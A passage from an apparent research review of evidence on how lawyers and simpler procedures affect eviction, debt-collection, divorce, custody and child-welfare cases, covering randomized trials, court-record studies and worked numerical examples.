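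Organized tenants may be more likely both to respond in writing and to seek legal help, so these patterns don't prove that responding leads to getting a lawyer. A randomized trial in the dissertation tested whether prompting tenants to take part would make a difference. Von Geldern and a Tacoma legal aid organization mailed some tenants a postcard before their first hearing. It urged them to attend, explained how to get legal help and told them they deserved the chance to defend themselves. The trial covered 712 hearings scheduled between January and May 2025, and a lottery assigned the postcard to 366 of them.

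Tenants attended 60.3% of the hearings for which they were sent a postcard and 52.0% of the others. This very cheap measure therefore brought in one more household for every 12 postcards sent. Tenants who were sent a postcard were also more likely to be screened for a free lawyer, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The effects on representation and eviction judgments were not significant either.

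The trial was too small to tell whether the postcard prevented eviction judgments. Even if everyone who attended because of it had gained a lawyer, and each lawyer had been as effective as Cassidy and Currie estimate for New York, eviction judgments would have fallen by less than 3 percentage points. The trial had 682 cases, about half of which ended in a judgment, so it could reliably detect only a drop of about 11 points or more. Detecting a 3-point drop would take roughly 9,000 cases.

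When courts ordered tenants to pay money, the amounts were 16.7% lower in the postcard group, a statistically significant difference. This result is less reliable than the one on attendance because it covers only the 235 cases with a money judgment. The postcard may have affected which cases ended in a money judgment, so the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

Bernal and Yuan (2025) ran a similar trial in Pima County, Arizona, where free lawyers were not widely available. According to von Geldern, mailing self-help materials to tenants there did not meaningfully raise attendance. He infers that tenants see little point in defending themselves without a lawyer. The two mailings and places differed in other ways, so a better test would randomly vary the offer of a lawyer within one court.

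### What happens to rents

Landlords can try to pass the cost of longer cases on to tenants through higher rents. In New York, Collinson and colleagues compared advertised rents on either side of ZIP code borders, within 1,000 meters of the border, before and after the program reached one side. Monthly rents on that side rose by $6 to $17 more than on the other side in the first year, and by $22 to $38 more in the second. The second-year difference, about 0.9% to 1.6% of the average advertised rent, was larger in ZIP codes with more evictions, as one would expect if the program caused it.

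Collinson and colleagues found small increases in condominium conversions and in permits for demolition and major alterations, so some apartments may have left the rental market. They found no sign that landlords were choosing tenants with better credit. Complaints about bad conditions rose slightly, which could mean landlords cut back on repairs or tenants became more willing to complain.

To find out whether tenants gained overall, they estimated the program's value to a tenant who does not yet know whether she will face eviction. Better results in court are worth $7.06 a month to the average tenant household. The program is worth another $2.08 as insurance, because it helps tenants when they have usually just lost income and each dollar matters more. Their smallest estimate of the second-year rent increase is $21.92, which costs tenants about $21.09 because some don't pay all their rent.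 Even with that estimate, tenants lose a net $11.95 a month.

That loss depends on several assumptions:

- The program raises representation by only 12.4 points, as in its early years. With a 25-point rise and the same rent increase, the loss shrinks to $2.67. With a 50-point rise, the effect becomes small or positive. But more representation would probably also push rents up further.
- Tenants throughout the covered ZIP codes pay the higher rent. The data show advertised rents for available apartments, and many existing tenants have rent-regulated leases, so the average tenant may pay less of the increase.
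- A lawyer's value comes from extra time in the home and fewer eviction judgments. The calculation leaves out smaller money judgments and relief from stress, which was the benefit Memphis tenants mentioned most often.
- The early roll-out is a good guide to a full program. If tenants at high risk of eviction moved to covered ZIP codes for the protection, rents there would have risen more than they would under a citywide program. If landlords raise rents more readily when their competitors do too, a citywide program would have a larger effect.

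Abramson (2026), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, a mathematical model of the rental market in San Diego County. Households in the model can lose income and stop paying rent, and landlords set rents high enough to cover that risk. Using results from a randomized trial in San Diego, Abramson assumes that lawyers lengthen eviction cases by about 31% and reduce the share of unpaid rent that evicted tenants must repay by 15 percentage points. In the model, giving a lawyer to every tenant facing an eviction case raises homelessness by 13% and slightly lowers households' welfare.

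How much delaying an eviction helps tenants depends on how long their financial troubles last. Abramson finds that most tenants fall behind after a job loss or divorce that reduces their income for a long time. Extra months in the home rarely let them catch up, but landlords lose income and charge higher rents as a result, which prices some poor households out of renting. If the losses were brief, delay would prevent more evictions. Rental assistance does better in the model because it keeps tenants from falling behind, and it saves more on services for homeless people than it costs. The Memphis trial also suggests that rent money matters, though it doesn't test Abramson's prediction about rents.

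Neither calculation accounts for whether the landlord should have won. In Abramson's model, landlords bring cases only against tenants who have stopped paying, and lawyers only slow those cases and reduce the debt. The model leaves out tenants who are sued over rent they have already paid and tenants whose rent the law would reduce because their heating is broken. A supporter of these programs could therefore argue that part of the rent increase comes from enforcing rights that tenants already had by law. The size of that part depends on how many tenants have valid defenses, which studies of judgments and rents don't measure.

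## Debt-collection records and cases that nobody contests

Unlike most tenants who have been studied, the usual defendant in a debt case neither comes to court nor asks for help. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, 5.5% of Californians facing a debt suit file an answer, and 2.3% have a lawyer. When the defendant doesn't file an answer, 56% of cases end in a default judgment.

Records from several courts show a similar pattern. *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research group Debt Collection Lab, analyzes 1.6 million cases from 16 counties. *Oregon Debt Collection Lawsuits*, a chartbook by the data consultancy January Advisors, covers every circuit court in Oregon. The Massachusetts Trial Court's *Small Claims and Civil Consumer Debt Actions* (2024) gives official figures for that state.

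| Courts and period | Defendants who answer | Defendants with a lawyer | Default judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 16 counties, 2011–2020 | 8% | about 2% | 49% of cases filed |
| Oregon, contract cases, 2017–2023 | 2.8% | under 1% | 65% of cases served |
| Oregon, small claims, 2017–2023 | 4.4% | lawyers generally not allowed | 68% of cases served |
| Massachusetts, 2023 | not reported | about 3% | 48% of cases closed |

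### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. California's 49% default rate covers every case filed, including those in which the plaintiff never delivered the papers. Plaintiffs filed proof of delivery in 77% of cases, and about 64% of those ended in default, close to Oregon's rate. California's answer rate also rises, to about 10%, when only those cases are counted. The two states therefore differ more in how many people answer than in how many default.

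Defendants have to pay a fee to answer a lawsuit in both California and Oregon. In California the fee starts at $225, and there is no single form for an answer. Defendants who can't afford the fee must fill out another form, which may require details of their household income, bank accounts and property. Aneja and colleagues point to Connecticut, which charges nothing and had an answer rate of 16% over a similar period. But Oregon charges less than California, $57 in small claims and $170 in contract cases, and fewer people answer there. Oregon courts approve 93% of requests to waive or defer the fee, yet only 17% of defendants who answer make such a request. Fees probably keep some people from answering, but they can't explain the whole difference between states.

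The likelihood of a default also seems to depend on how the plaintiff notifies the defendant of the lawsuit. In a sample of 1,000 Oregon cases, January Advisors found defaults in 65% of cases where someone handed the court papers to the defendant and 93% of those where the plaintiff used a substitute such as a newspaper notice. Courts usually allow a substitute only after other methods have failed, so these defendants were already the hardest to reach.

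### Courts that need no written answer

In most courts that hear debt cases, a defendant who doesn't first file a written answer may have no hearing to attend. Only four states let defendants skip the written answer in every debt case. Another 19 states and Washington, D.C., let them skip it in small claims court. In those cases, the court sets a date, and the defendant can show up and dispute the debt.

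Defendants take part far more often in small claims courts that don't require them to file an answer. January Advisors estimates that 20% to 46% of defendants appear in Minnesota's small claims court and 30% to 68% in Utah's, compared with answer rates of 3% to 13% in five courts that require an answer. The appearance ranges are wide because court records don't always show who appeared. The lower figures count agreements and contested judgments, while the upper figures add dismissals, some of which may have happened without the defendant.

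Small claims courts also handle smaller debts and have simpler procedures, so the written-answer requirement may not explain the difference. Oregon is a useful test because it requires an answer even in small claims.

| State | Default rate in ordinary civil court | Default rate in small claims | Written answer required in small claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 71% | 29% | No |
| Minnesota | 82% | 54% | No |
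| Oregon | 65% | 68% | Yes |

Oregon's small claims courts have slightly more defaults than its ordinary courts, which suggests that small sums and simple procedures aren't enough to get defendants to respond. But the evidence covers only three states, and plaintiffs often choose which court to use, so the cases in each may differ in ways that affect default.

January Advisors tried to account for how plaintiffs choose between the two kinds of court. It modeled that choice using cases from Minnesota and Marion County, Indiana, then applied the model to California. It estimated that no longer requiring a written answer would bring 5,000 to 12,400 more Californians to court. If that is a yearly figure, it equals 2% to 5% of the roughly 250,000 debt suits filed in the 16 counties in 2019. This gain is much smaller than the raw gap between the courts suggests.

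Defendants who come to court may still agree to pay. The Pew Charitable Trusts reviewed 400 cases filed in Missouri and Connecticut in 2024 that ended in agreements. Defendants negotiated a lower principal in 46% of the Missouri cases and 43% of the Connecticut ones, and most of them kept to the payment plan. By contrast, 96% of Oregon's default judgments exceed the original claim because plaintiffs add court costs, interest and other fees.

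Defendants who appeared did better in those comparisons, but people who reach an agreement may have more money or weaker objections than people who stay home. An agreement can also be a mistake. Seven people in the Connecticut sample said they owed the debt and lived on a fixed income, and six of them entered payment plans even though the law probably protected their income from seizure. A rule that brings more defendants to court helps the court hear their side only if they know what to say.

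### Why uncontested cases suit bulk filers

Debt plaintiffs are among the clearest examples of repeat players. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports up to 4.7 million debt suits nationwide in 2022. The ten largest filers' share of debt cases rose from 64% in 2019 to 80% in 2024 in Connecticut, and from 28% to 47% in Indiana. Nine companies filed 71% of Massachusetts's cases in 2023, and two law firms filed nearly half of a sample of Oregon contract cases.

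Most of these suits are for small amounts. Half of Oregon's are for less than $1,549, which would hardly pay for a contested hearing, so filing them makes business sense only if each one costs very little.

Debt buyers save money by purchasing accounts with few documents. Aneja and colleagues report that a buyer typically gets a spreadsheet with names, balances and a few dates, but seldom the original contract or account statements. Sellers often refuse to guarantee its accuracy, and each resale can add errors or lose more records. Collection firms also save on staff by using "coverage attorneys", who stand in for a firm's own lawyers at court hearings. Rosenbloom (2026), who directs a consumer protection clinic at Harvard, calls for tighter rules on these attorneys.

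Debt buyers spend little on proof when few defendants respond. Suppose a debt buyer sues 1,000 people for $1,500 each and must spend $400 per contested case to obtain records and prepare a lawyer. Proof costs an average of $16 per suit if 4% of defendants contest and $160 if 40% do. The debt buyer can also drop the contested cases and collect on the rest, so it has little reason to check a claim before filing.

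*Drawn to Action* (2017), an article in Harvard's magazine The Practice, argues that defendants who show up have a very good chance of winning because the plaintiff may have no evidence ready. This is plausible, since a plaintiff may decide that proving a $900 debt isn't worth the trouble. But that can happen even when the debt is valid, so these wins don't show how often the debt was invalid.

The National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves state judges, has hypothesized that AI has made complaints easier to produce, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Contract filings, which include debt suits, rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil filings did not rise in the same way. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so generative AI can explain little of that year's increase. Plaintiffs were also returning to court after the pandemic. The hypothesis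 is plausible for later years, but nobody has tested it on individual filers.

### Separating a response from a lawyer

In *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits*, Wherry and Hill (2024) studied 190,085 completed cases from 2020 to 2022 in Harris County, Texas; New Haven County, Connecticut; Philadelphia; and St. Louis County, Missouri. Having a lawyer was associated with a 91.1% lower likelihood of a default judgment.

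Most of this very large apparent effect comes from how it is measured. A defendant whose lawyer enters the case has, almost by definition, responded, and default judgments go mostly against people who haven't. Comparing defendants with and without lawyers therefore largely means comparing people who responded with people who mostly didn't.

On average in California, 80 of every 1,000 defendants respond. About 30% of those 80, or 24 people, have a lawyer, and the other 56 respond alone. Courts enter default judgments against 490 of the 920 who don't respond. Aneja and colleagues count a judgment as a default only if the defendant filed no response.

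| Group | Defendants | Default judgments | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded with a lawyer | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Responded without a lawyer | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| Did not respond | 920 | 490 | 53% |

Among these people, the default rate is 0% for those with a lawyer and 50% for those without, a reduction of 100%. But the 56 people who responded without a lawyer also have a default rate of 0%, so a lawyer can't reduce the rate among defendants who have responded.

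Lawyers may still have prevented some defaults, because some of the 24 clients might never have responded without one. They prevented none if all 24 would have responded anyway, and about 13 if none would have responded and the group would have defaulted at the same 53% rate. Even 13 is small compared with the 490 defaults. The court file seldom shows whether a client found a lawyer before or after deciding to fight, so it can't establish how many defaults lawyers prevented.

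The example also shows where extra help would reduce defaults. Giving lawyers to the 56 people who responded alone would prevent no defaults, while getting 56 of the absent defendants to respond without lawyers would prevent about 30, if they resemble the rest of that group. The example doesn't cover who wins after responding, and a lawyer might well get a case dismissed or the debt reduced at that stage.

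*More Than a Lawyer* (Aspromonte, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, makes the same separation with real cases, using 531,959 debt suits filed in Los Angeles between 2012 and 2022. Among defendants who responded, 26.5% of those without a lawyer and 25.7% of those with one ended up with a default. (The rates are above zero because Aspromonte, unlike Aneja and colleagues, counts some defaults in cases where the defendant had responded.) In one of the thesis's statistical models, having a lawyer is associated with a default rate 10 to 13 percentage points lower. Matching defendants on traits recorded before the lawyer could affect the case cuts the estimate to 4.7 points.

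Aspromonte concludes that the main barrier is getting defendants to participate, and that lowering it would probably do more than expanding access to lawyers alone. The evidence supports this for defaults, but it is much weaker on whether lawyers help people who have responded. In Aspromonte's thesis, defendants with lawyers paid about $28 more than comparable defendants without them, mostly in interest and fees, but matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups. In Aneja and colleagues' data on debt-buyer cases, 22% of people who responded to a claim under $10,000 had a lawyer, compared with 46% of those who responded to a claim over $25,000, and people with more at stake may also have harder cases.

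### Making debt buyers show their records

A court can also require proof even if the defendant doesn't ask for it. As of January 2023, 21 states and Washington, D.C., had laws specifically on debt claims by debt buyers and other third parties, according to *New data capture details of debt collection lawsuit process as of* (2024), an announcement by CPHLR, a public health law center at Temple University.

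Protective laws don't always go with better results for defendants. Wherry and Hill found that people in the two places with better grades on a consumer-protection scorecard were slightly more than twice as likely to have a default judgment against them as people in the other two. The comparison covers only four places, so another difference between their courts could explain the result. The scorecard also combines many protections, and some, such as limits on seizing wages, matter only after judgment.

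California's documentation law allows a more focused test. Since 2014, a debt buyer suing over a debt sold after the law took effect has had to state in its complaint who has owned the debt, the balance when the original creditor wrote it off, and the date of the last payment or default. It must also attach a document showing that the defendant agreed to the debt. To get a default judgment, it must submit business records and a sworn statement that they are authentic, and a judge, not a clerk, reviews the request.

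The law doesn't apply to banks and other original creditors, so Aneja and colleagues compared how results changed for debt buyers and for original creditors in cases filed from 2011 to 2020. Researchers used the same difference-in-differences method in Kansas City.

| Outcome | Change for debt buyers relative to original creditors |
|---|---|
| Number of suits filed | No significant change |
| Size of claims | No significant change |
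| Defendants who responded | No significant change |
| Cases with proof that the defendant received the papers | Up about 5 percentage points |
| Default judgments | Down 7 points for about three and a half years, then back to the earlier gap |
| Time to judgment | Up 10 weeks for almost three years, then back to the earlier gap |
| Lawyers among defendants who responded | Down 15 points |

The most informative result is the drop in defaults, about 70 fewer default judgments for every 1,000 suits by debt buyers. Defendants were no more likely to respond, so more opposition from them can't explain the drop. More likely, judges turned down some requests for default judgment, or debt buyers took longer to assemble their papers and gave up on some cases. The court was checking the claims itself and did not need a defendant to contest them.

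By 2019 the effect had disappeared. Debt buyers may have learned to supply the right papers, which would mean the law had improved their records. The state also introduced a standard form for these default requests in 2018, which may have made compliance easier. Or judges may have stopped looking closely. Aneja and colleagues cite an audit that found default judgments without the required documents. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the surviving judgments were correct, and docket data can't show which is right.

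The fall in representation is harder to interpret. Aneja and colleagues suggest that fuller complaints may have persuaded defendants that a lawyer couldn't help, or that legal aid offices moved toward limited help that dockets don't record. The 15-point fall is also relative to defendants facing original creditors. Across all cases with a response, the share with a lawyer rose from about 18% to 48% over the decade, so representation in debt-buyer cases may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

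Oregon began requiring similar disclosures from debt buyers in 2018, and they later filed fewer contract cases. January Advisors treats the law and the pandemic as possible causes, but doesn't compare Oregon with a place that kept its old rules. Compliance was also patchy. In 2023, plaintiffs still filed nearly a fifth of consumer debt cases under the wrong category, which makes it harder for a court to identify those that need the extra disclosures.

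### Trials of help for debtors

One randomized trial has tested a way to get debt defendants to respond. It began with a group of lawyers who offered free help outside the courtrooms of the Boston Municipal Court. *The Practice* reports that the lawyers outnumbered their clients three to one because the people they wanted to help weren't coming to court.

Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, randomly divided defendants into three groups. The first got no mailing. The second got a letter illustrated with cartoons, check-box answer forms, addressed envelopes, a map to the courthouse and a sticky note for the calendar. The third got a postcard announcing the package, then the same package with stamps on the envelopes. Both mailings roughly doubled the share of defendants who took part, whether by filing an answer or attending the first hearing, and the stamps and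 postcard made no detectable difference.

If a mailing doubled the response rate in the California example, 80 more people would respond and about 43 fewer would default. The mailing would prevent more than three times as many defaults as the lawyers in the example could have, for the cost of printing and postage. The 8-point gain in participation would be about the same as the gain from a postcard sent to tenants in Tacoma. But results from Boston may not hold in California, and people who respond because of a letter may not default at the average rate. The reported results also cover only participation, so they don't show whether the people who responded ended up paying less.

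Even after such a gain, 840 of the 1,000 defendants would still not respond. *Default Procedures* (2025), an article in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, describes better notice and access to legal advice as essential but predicts that many defendants will still not participate. If that is right, courts that rely on defendants to raise objections will keep deciding many claims without hearing any.

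Nobody has yet published a randomized test of lawyers for debtors. *Improving the Lives of Individuals in Financial Distress* (Jiménez, Greiner and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned test for people facing credit card suits, which would randomly offer some defendants a lawyer and some an incentive to take financial counseling. J-PAL's project page, *Improving the Lives of Individuals in Financial Distress in the United States*, places the project in Maine in 2014 and lists only the article that set out the plan.

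A later version moved to small claims courts in Connecticut. Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica (2017), in *Financial Distress Research Project*, registered a trial that would randomly assign 1,200 people either a lawyer or a cartoon self-help packet, and either live financial counseling or a paper version. The trial was due to end in June 2022. Its registry entry, last updated in August 2017, still describes it as ongoing and lists no data or papers, and no results appear to have been published elsewhere.

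That design would not show how having a lawyer compares with having no help, because every participant gets some help, as in the Massachusetts eviction trials. It also leaves out defendants who never respond to anything, because participants join by calling a telephone number.

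## Evidence from family courts

Most debt defendants lose because they never respond to a lawsuit. People who want a divorce can similarly fail because they can't start a case, even when nobody opposes them. In the United States only a court can end a marriage, so they stay married. In *Trapped in Marriage*, Degnan, Ferriss, Greiner and colleagues (2018) tested how much having a lawyer changes a person's chance of getting divorced.

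Between January 2011 and July 2013, researchers randomized 311 poor residents of Philadelphia who wanted a divorce and said their spouses had not sued them. All had applied to Philadelphia VIP, a nonprofit that matches clients with volunteer lawyers and was the last resort for free representation in a divorce. VIP tried to find a volunteer for 74 of them. The other 237, the control group, got a referral to self-help materials or, in a few cases, to a reduced-fee lawyer, along with an offer to answer questions by telephone. In the first group, 88% got a lawyer, compared with roughly 37% of the control group.

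VIP's staff sent the researchers only people who seemed to have legal grounds for divorce. About 80% cited mutual consent or a two-year separation, neither of which requires proof that a spouse did something wrong. It is therefore fairly clear who should have obtained a divorce, which is rare in studies of lawyers.

| Outcome | VIP sought a lawyer | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Case filed in Philadelphia within 18 months | 54.1% | 13.9% |
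| Divorced in Philadelphia within 36 months | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| Case filed in any of seven counties within 18 months | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| Divorced in any of seven counties within 36 months | 50.0% | 25.3% |

The abstract of the journal version, Greiner, Degnan and colleagues' *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (2021), gives the Philadelphia divorce rates of 46% and 9%. Those figures alone make the controls look less able to divorce than they were. The researchers found 51 filings involving controls in the distant rural counties of Cameron and Potter, and only five involving the other group. These counties charged about $85, against $329 in Philadelphia, and handled uncontested divorces by mail. But they did not waive the fee for outsiders, a spouse could have the case dismissed because it belonged in Philadelphia, and any court appearance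 meant a ten-hour round trip. The Philadelphia figures show how usable the local court was, while the seven-county figures better show whether people got divorced.

The share of applicants for whom VIP could seek a lawyer fell from half to 15% during the trial, as another legal aid office cut back and sent VIP more people. After adjusting for this, Degnan and colleagues estimate that VIP's effort to find a lawyer raised the seven-county divorce rate by 29 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 41). They estimate that having a lawyer raised it by 64 points, but this figure is much less certain (95% interval 27 to 90), partly because court files showed whether someone in the control group had a lawyer only if there was a case.

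### Procedure without a dispute

These lawyers had little to argue about. The 45 cases on file for the group offered help included one live hearing and three contested motions, none of which a judge decided. Only three opposing spouses had lawyers. Of the 37 people in this group who got divorced, 30 received an order that ended the marriage and did nothing else. The volunteers mostly completed forms, had them delivered to the other spouse and kept the case moving.

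Without a lawyer, an applicant had to do that work herself. The court's self-help center didn't assist with simple divorces. It sent people to a law library several blocks away, which sold a 166-page manual for $16.20 to anyone who couldn't print it at home. The instructions for the first document filled ten pages. To avoid the filing fee, she had to prove her poverty with paperwork, whereas a lawyer could certify that a client couldn't pay.

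She then had 30 days to get the papers to her spouse. Even if both wanted the divorce, they had to wait 90 days before signing consent forms, then file them within 30 days of signing. Unless her spouse waived notice, another 20-day wait followed. She also had to file a "Praecipe to Transmit the Record", which asks the court to send the case to a judge for a final order. If she missed a step, the case sat in the court's files indefinitely.

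According to the manual, the last form was available only from the court, and applicants had to fill it in on a typewriter, without correction fluid. The court disputed this and told the researchers that it accepted forms litigants had produced themselves and that its staff fixed errors. But in 2018 a staff lawyer at VIP still believed the typewriter rule applied, and an applicant who relied on the manual would have believed it too.

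Roughly four-fifths of the gap between the groups comes from people who never had a case on file. Across the seven counties, 82% of people in the first group who had a case got divorced, compared with 70% of controls who had one. If controls with a case had divorced at that higher rate, about 30% of all controls would have divorced, still far below the first group's 50%. The four-fifths figure is approximate because the controls who managed to file were probably unusually capable or had simpler cases.

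Degnan and colleagues did not interview the people who never filed, but they speculate that the process looked overwhelming to people already coping with a lot. Some were also confused about basic facts. In a separate group of 60 people who said their spouses had already sued them, only 28 had an earlier case on file with the court, though a few may have invented a lawsuit in the hope of getting a lawyer sooner.

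Of the 237 controls, only 12 got divorced with neither a lawyer nor a spouse who filed first, and only one of those divorces was in Philadelphia. Under the test that contest models suggest, the problem is absence and has little to do with skill at argument. A simpler procedure might therefore achieve much of what the lawyers did. Degnan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and see little support in their results for a right to a lawyer, since they don't expect legal aid budgets ever to grow enough. However, the trial did not test a simpler procedure, and its participants had all completed an interview of 45 to 60 minutes with VIP. People who couldn't complete such an interview might need more help than shorter forms would give them.

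### Protection orders and custody

A protection order forbids an abusive person from threatening, contacting or approaching the person who requests it. Applicants with lawyers could win these orders far more often than those without, even if the lawyers made no difference. Suppose judges grant 80% of requests backed by strong evidence, such as a police report, and 30% of the rest, whether or not the applicant has a lawyer. A legal aid office takes 100 cases, 90 of them strong, and its clients get 75 orders. Of 100 applicants without lawyers, 30 have strong cases, and the group gets 45 orders. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the office's choice of cases.

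Selection works differently in custody cases. Legal aid offices often give priority to clients who have suffered violence. The office that sent more people to VIP had stopped taking divorces unless they involved domestic violence or another special circumstance. Its remaining divorce clients would have had stronger reasons to ask a court to limit the other parent's contact with the children. They might also have faced more determined opponents, and an abuser who controls the family's money can hire a lawyer. A comparison of court files could therefore overstate or understate how effective lawyers are.

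Adjusting for the severity of the violence doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can use only what is in the case file, and part of a lawyer's job is to add police reports and medical records to it. Suppose two mothers have suffered the same violence, and only the one with a lawyer documents it. A study that compares her with other mothers whose files contain similar documents will miss her lawyer's help in producing them. Random assignment avoids this if researchers measure the violence before the lawyer starts work.

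### Why winning is a poor measure

Counting wins is less informative in custody cases than in eviction cases, where it at least shows how many tenants keep their homes. A custody decision is supposed to serve the child rather than either parent, and every win for one parent is a loss for the other. Suppose judges choose the better home in 60 of 100 disputes when neither parent has a lawyer, and in 80 when both do. The average parent's chance of winning is 50% either way, so a study that counted only wins would miss the improvement.

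If only the mother has a lawyer, her chance of winning may rise because the lawyer exposes a real danger to the child or because the lawyer hides one, and the number of wins alone is not enough to tell which.

Degnan and colleagues know of no way to discover the right result in a legal dispute, so they propose the result a competent lawyer would obtain as the benchmark. This works well for an uncontested divorce. In a custody dispute, competent lawyers for the mother and the father would aim for different results, so the benchmark depends on which parent gets the lawyer. The result when both parents have lawyers is a more sensible benchmark, but even then the more skillful lawyer may prevail.

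The adversarial safeguard can also fail when two parents without lawyers are evenly matched. Neither may know that a school report or a doctor's letter would matter, and a judge who relies on the parties for evidence will then never see it.

### Legal aid cuts in England and Wales

In April 2013, the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 removed public funding in England and Wales from most private family cases, which are disputes between individuals over divorce, money or children. This created something close to a natural experiment on parents without lawyers. Trinder writes in *Taking Responsibility?* that legal aid remained available mainly to victims of domestic violence, and attributes the cuts to both finance and ideology.

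The most detailed study of people without lawyers in these courts covers the period just before the cuts. For the Ministry of Justice, Trinder and colleagues (2014) sampled 151 cases between January and March 2013. They observed a hearing in each, examined the court file and interviewed the parties and professionals. *Litigants in person in private family law cases*, a University of Exeter summary of the project, reports that most people without a lawyer couldn't afford one, and only about a quarter went without even partly by choice. Only a small minority, including some people with a good education or professional experience, could handle every part of their case competently.

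These findings suggest that the cuts would leave many more people unable to present their cases well. They don't measure how the cuts affected case outcomes, because all the fieldwork took place before them. A study of this kind also can't show how those 151 cases would have ended if everyone had had a lawyer.

According to Solicitors Journal's *MoJ report recommends legal advice for litigants in person*, ministry statistics published in the same week as the report showed that hearings without any lawyers had become shorter relative to hearings with lawyers on both sides. The journal contrasts this with a survey by Resolution, an organization of family lawyers, in which 80% of respondents said that a client's legal costs rise when another party has no lawyer.

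The official comparison and the account from Resolution's members could both be true, because the comparison leaves out the cases those members described, in which only one party has a lawyer. The members also have a financial interest in more people hiring lawyers. A short hearing is hard to interpret, since the parents may have agreed on most points or neither may have known what to raise. In contest models, too, an outmatched party may put up little resistance even with a good case.

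Comparing people with and without lawyers after 2013 would be misleading, because the legal aid cuts changed who was in each group. Suppose 200 parents have lawyers through legal aid, and half of them report domestic violence. Courts limit the other parent's contact in 60% of the cases with reported violence and 20% of the others, or 40% overall. After the cuts, only the parents who report violence keep their lawyers. Even if courts decide every case as before, the rate for parents with lawyers rises to 60%, which makes lawyers appear more effective.

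A better study would follow all family cases before and after April 2013, whether or not the parties had lawyers, and compare the types of case that lost funding with those that kept it. Even that design would be less reliable if parents who lost legal aid stopped going to court, because their disputes would be missing from the records, much like the people in Philadelphia who never filed for divorce.

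### Parents facing the state

In a child-welfare case, a public agency accuses a parent of abuse or neglect and may ask a court to place the child in foster care. Most American states give these parents a right to a lawyer, so researchers have mainly compared better representation with ordinary representation. They usually measure how long it takes a child to reach a permanent home, whether by returning to the parents, being adopted or living with a legal guardian.

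In 2000, Washington State spent three times as much on lawyers for its child-welfare system as on lawyers for the parents who opposed it, according to The Nation's *Defending the Family*. That year the state began a program that paid parents' lawyers better, trained them and limited them to 80 open cases each. It also provided one social worker for every four lawyers, who could help parents find housing or drug treatment. The Nation reports that the share of cases in which children returned home then rose from 37% to 56%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in those years could explain some of the rise.

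Courtney, Hook and Orme (2011), in *Evaluation of the Impact of Enhanced Parental Legal Representation*, used a stronger design. The program reached counties at different times, which allowed the same kind of comparison as the staggered start of New York City's program for tenants. The researchers followed 12,104 children, who first entered care between 2004 and 2007, until the end of 2008. They adjusted for age, race, the reason for removal and other recorded traits.

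Children returned to their parents at an 11% higher rate where the program operated, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The adoption rate was 83% higher, and the rate at which children went to live with guardians was about twice as high. Courtney and colleagues estimate that a statewide program would have returned children to their parents about a month sooner and placed the others in permanent homes about a year sooner.

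Children were adopted sooner when parents had better lawyers, but an adoption usually means that the parent has lost the child for good, so counting wins would make the program look harmful. The program's founders had expected faster adoptions. They argued that a parent who trusts her lawyer may accept sooner that she can't care for the child, and that the lawyer can often negotiate continued contact after the adoption. Some agency social workers and government lawyers had predicted that parents' lawyers would use delaying tactics. The results don't support that fear, although counties may have changed other practices at the same time or begun to receive easier cases. The study also can't separate the effect of the lawyers from that of the social workers.

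*Effects of an interdisciplinary approach to parental representation in child welfare* (Gerber, Pang and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of legal representation for parents in 9,582 New York City families with cases filed from 2007 to 2014. All the parents had qualified lawyers from early in the case. Some had private lawyers from a court panel, who worked alone and could ask the court to pay for a social worker. Others had lawyers from nonprofit offices, who worked in teams with social workers and "parent advocates", people who had been through such a case themselves. The researchers matched families that were about equally likely to get a nonprofit lawyer, based on recorded details including the judge and the allegations.

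Children were just as likely to enter foster care whether their parents had office lawyers or panel lawyers. Over four years, however, children in families with office lawyers spent an average of 47 fewer days in care (95% interval 20 to 75). That average includes many children who never entered care. Gerber and colleagues get their headline figure of 118 days by attributing the whole difference to the children who did. In a separate model of only the children who entered care, an estimated 65% of those whose parents had office lawyers were back with their parents four years after entering, compared with 60% of those whose parents had panel lawyers.

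The result on days in care is fragile. Gerber and colleagues calculated that it could lose statistical significance if some unrecorded trait changed a family's odds of getting an office lawyer by little more than 10%. For example, a judge might tend to send parents who seemed ready to cooperate to the offices. Their main worry was that courts had changed how they assigned lawyers in later years, but cases from 2007 to 2009 alone gave a similar difference of 41 days. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out others.

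Selection more easily explains the results of other American studies in Gerber and colleagues' review. In about 500 cases from California and Colorado, children were more likely to go home if the mother's lawyer had attended the early hearings, but mothers who stay in touch with their lawyers may also be better placed to get their children back. A Detroit program reported that none of the 110 children in its prevention cases entered foster care. It had no comparison group and may have accepted families who were likely to stay together anyway.

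Faster cases benefit children only if their new homes are safe. In New York, the researchers found virtually no difference in confirmed reports of later abuse or neglect, though such reports miss whatever the agency never discovers. The best evidence comes from Chile, where the government randomized the introduction of Mi Abogado ("My Lawyer"), a program of enhanced legal aid for children living in institutions. Cooper, Doyle and Hojman (2025), in *Effects of Enhanced Legal Aid in Child Welfare*, found that the program shortened children's time in care without increasing later maltreatment or returns to care. The children also had less contact with the criminal justice system and attended school more. The program provided legal aid to children, not their parents, so its success doesn't settle whether the American cases moved faster because the agency faced a stronger opponent.

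## What lawyers change in a case, and whether the result was right

Each study covers one kind of case in one place. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur has twice pooled such studies to find out how much better people with lawyers do across civil cases, and why. She concludes that lawyers help mainly by getting people through routine procedures and by making courts follow their own rules. If she is right, a helpful judge could do part of a lawyer's work, and having a lawyer should make the result more accurate. Researchers have tested the first idea by observing courtrooms, but very few have tested the second, because it requires knowing who should have won.

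### Pooled studies

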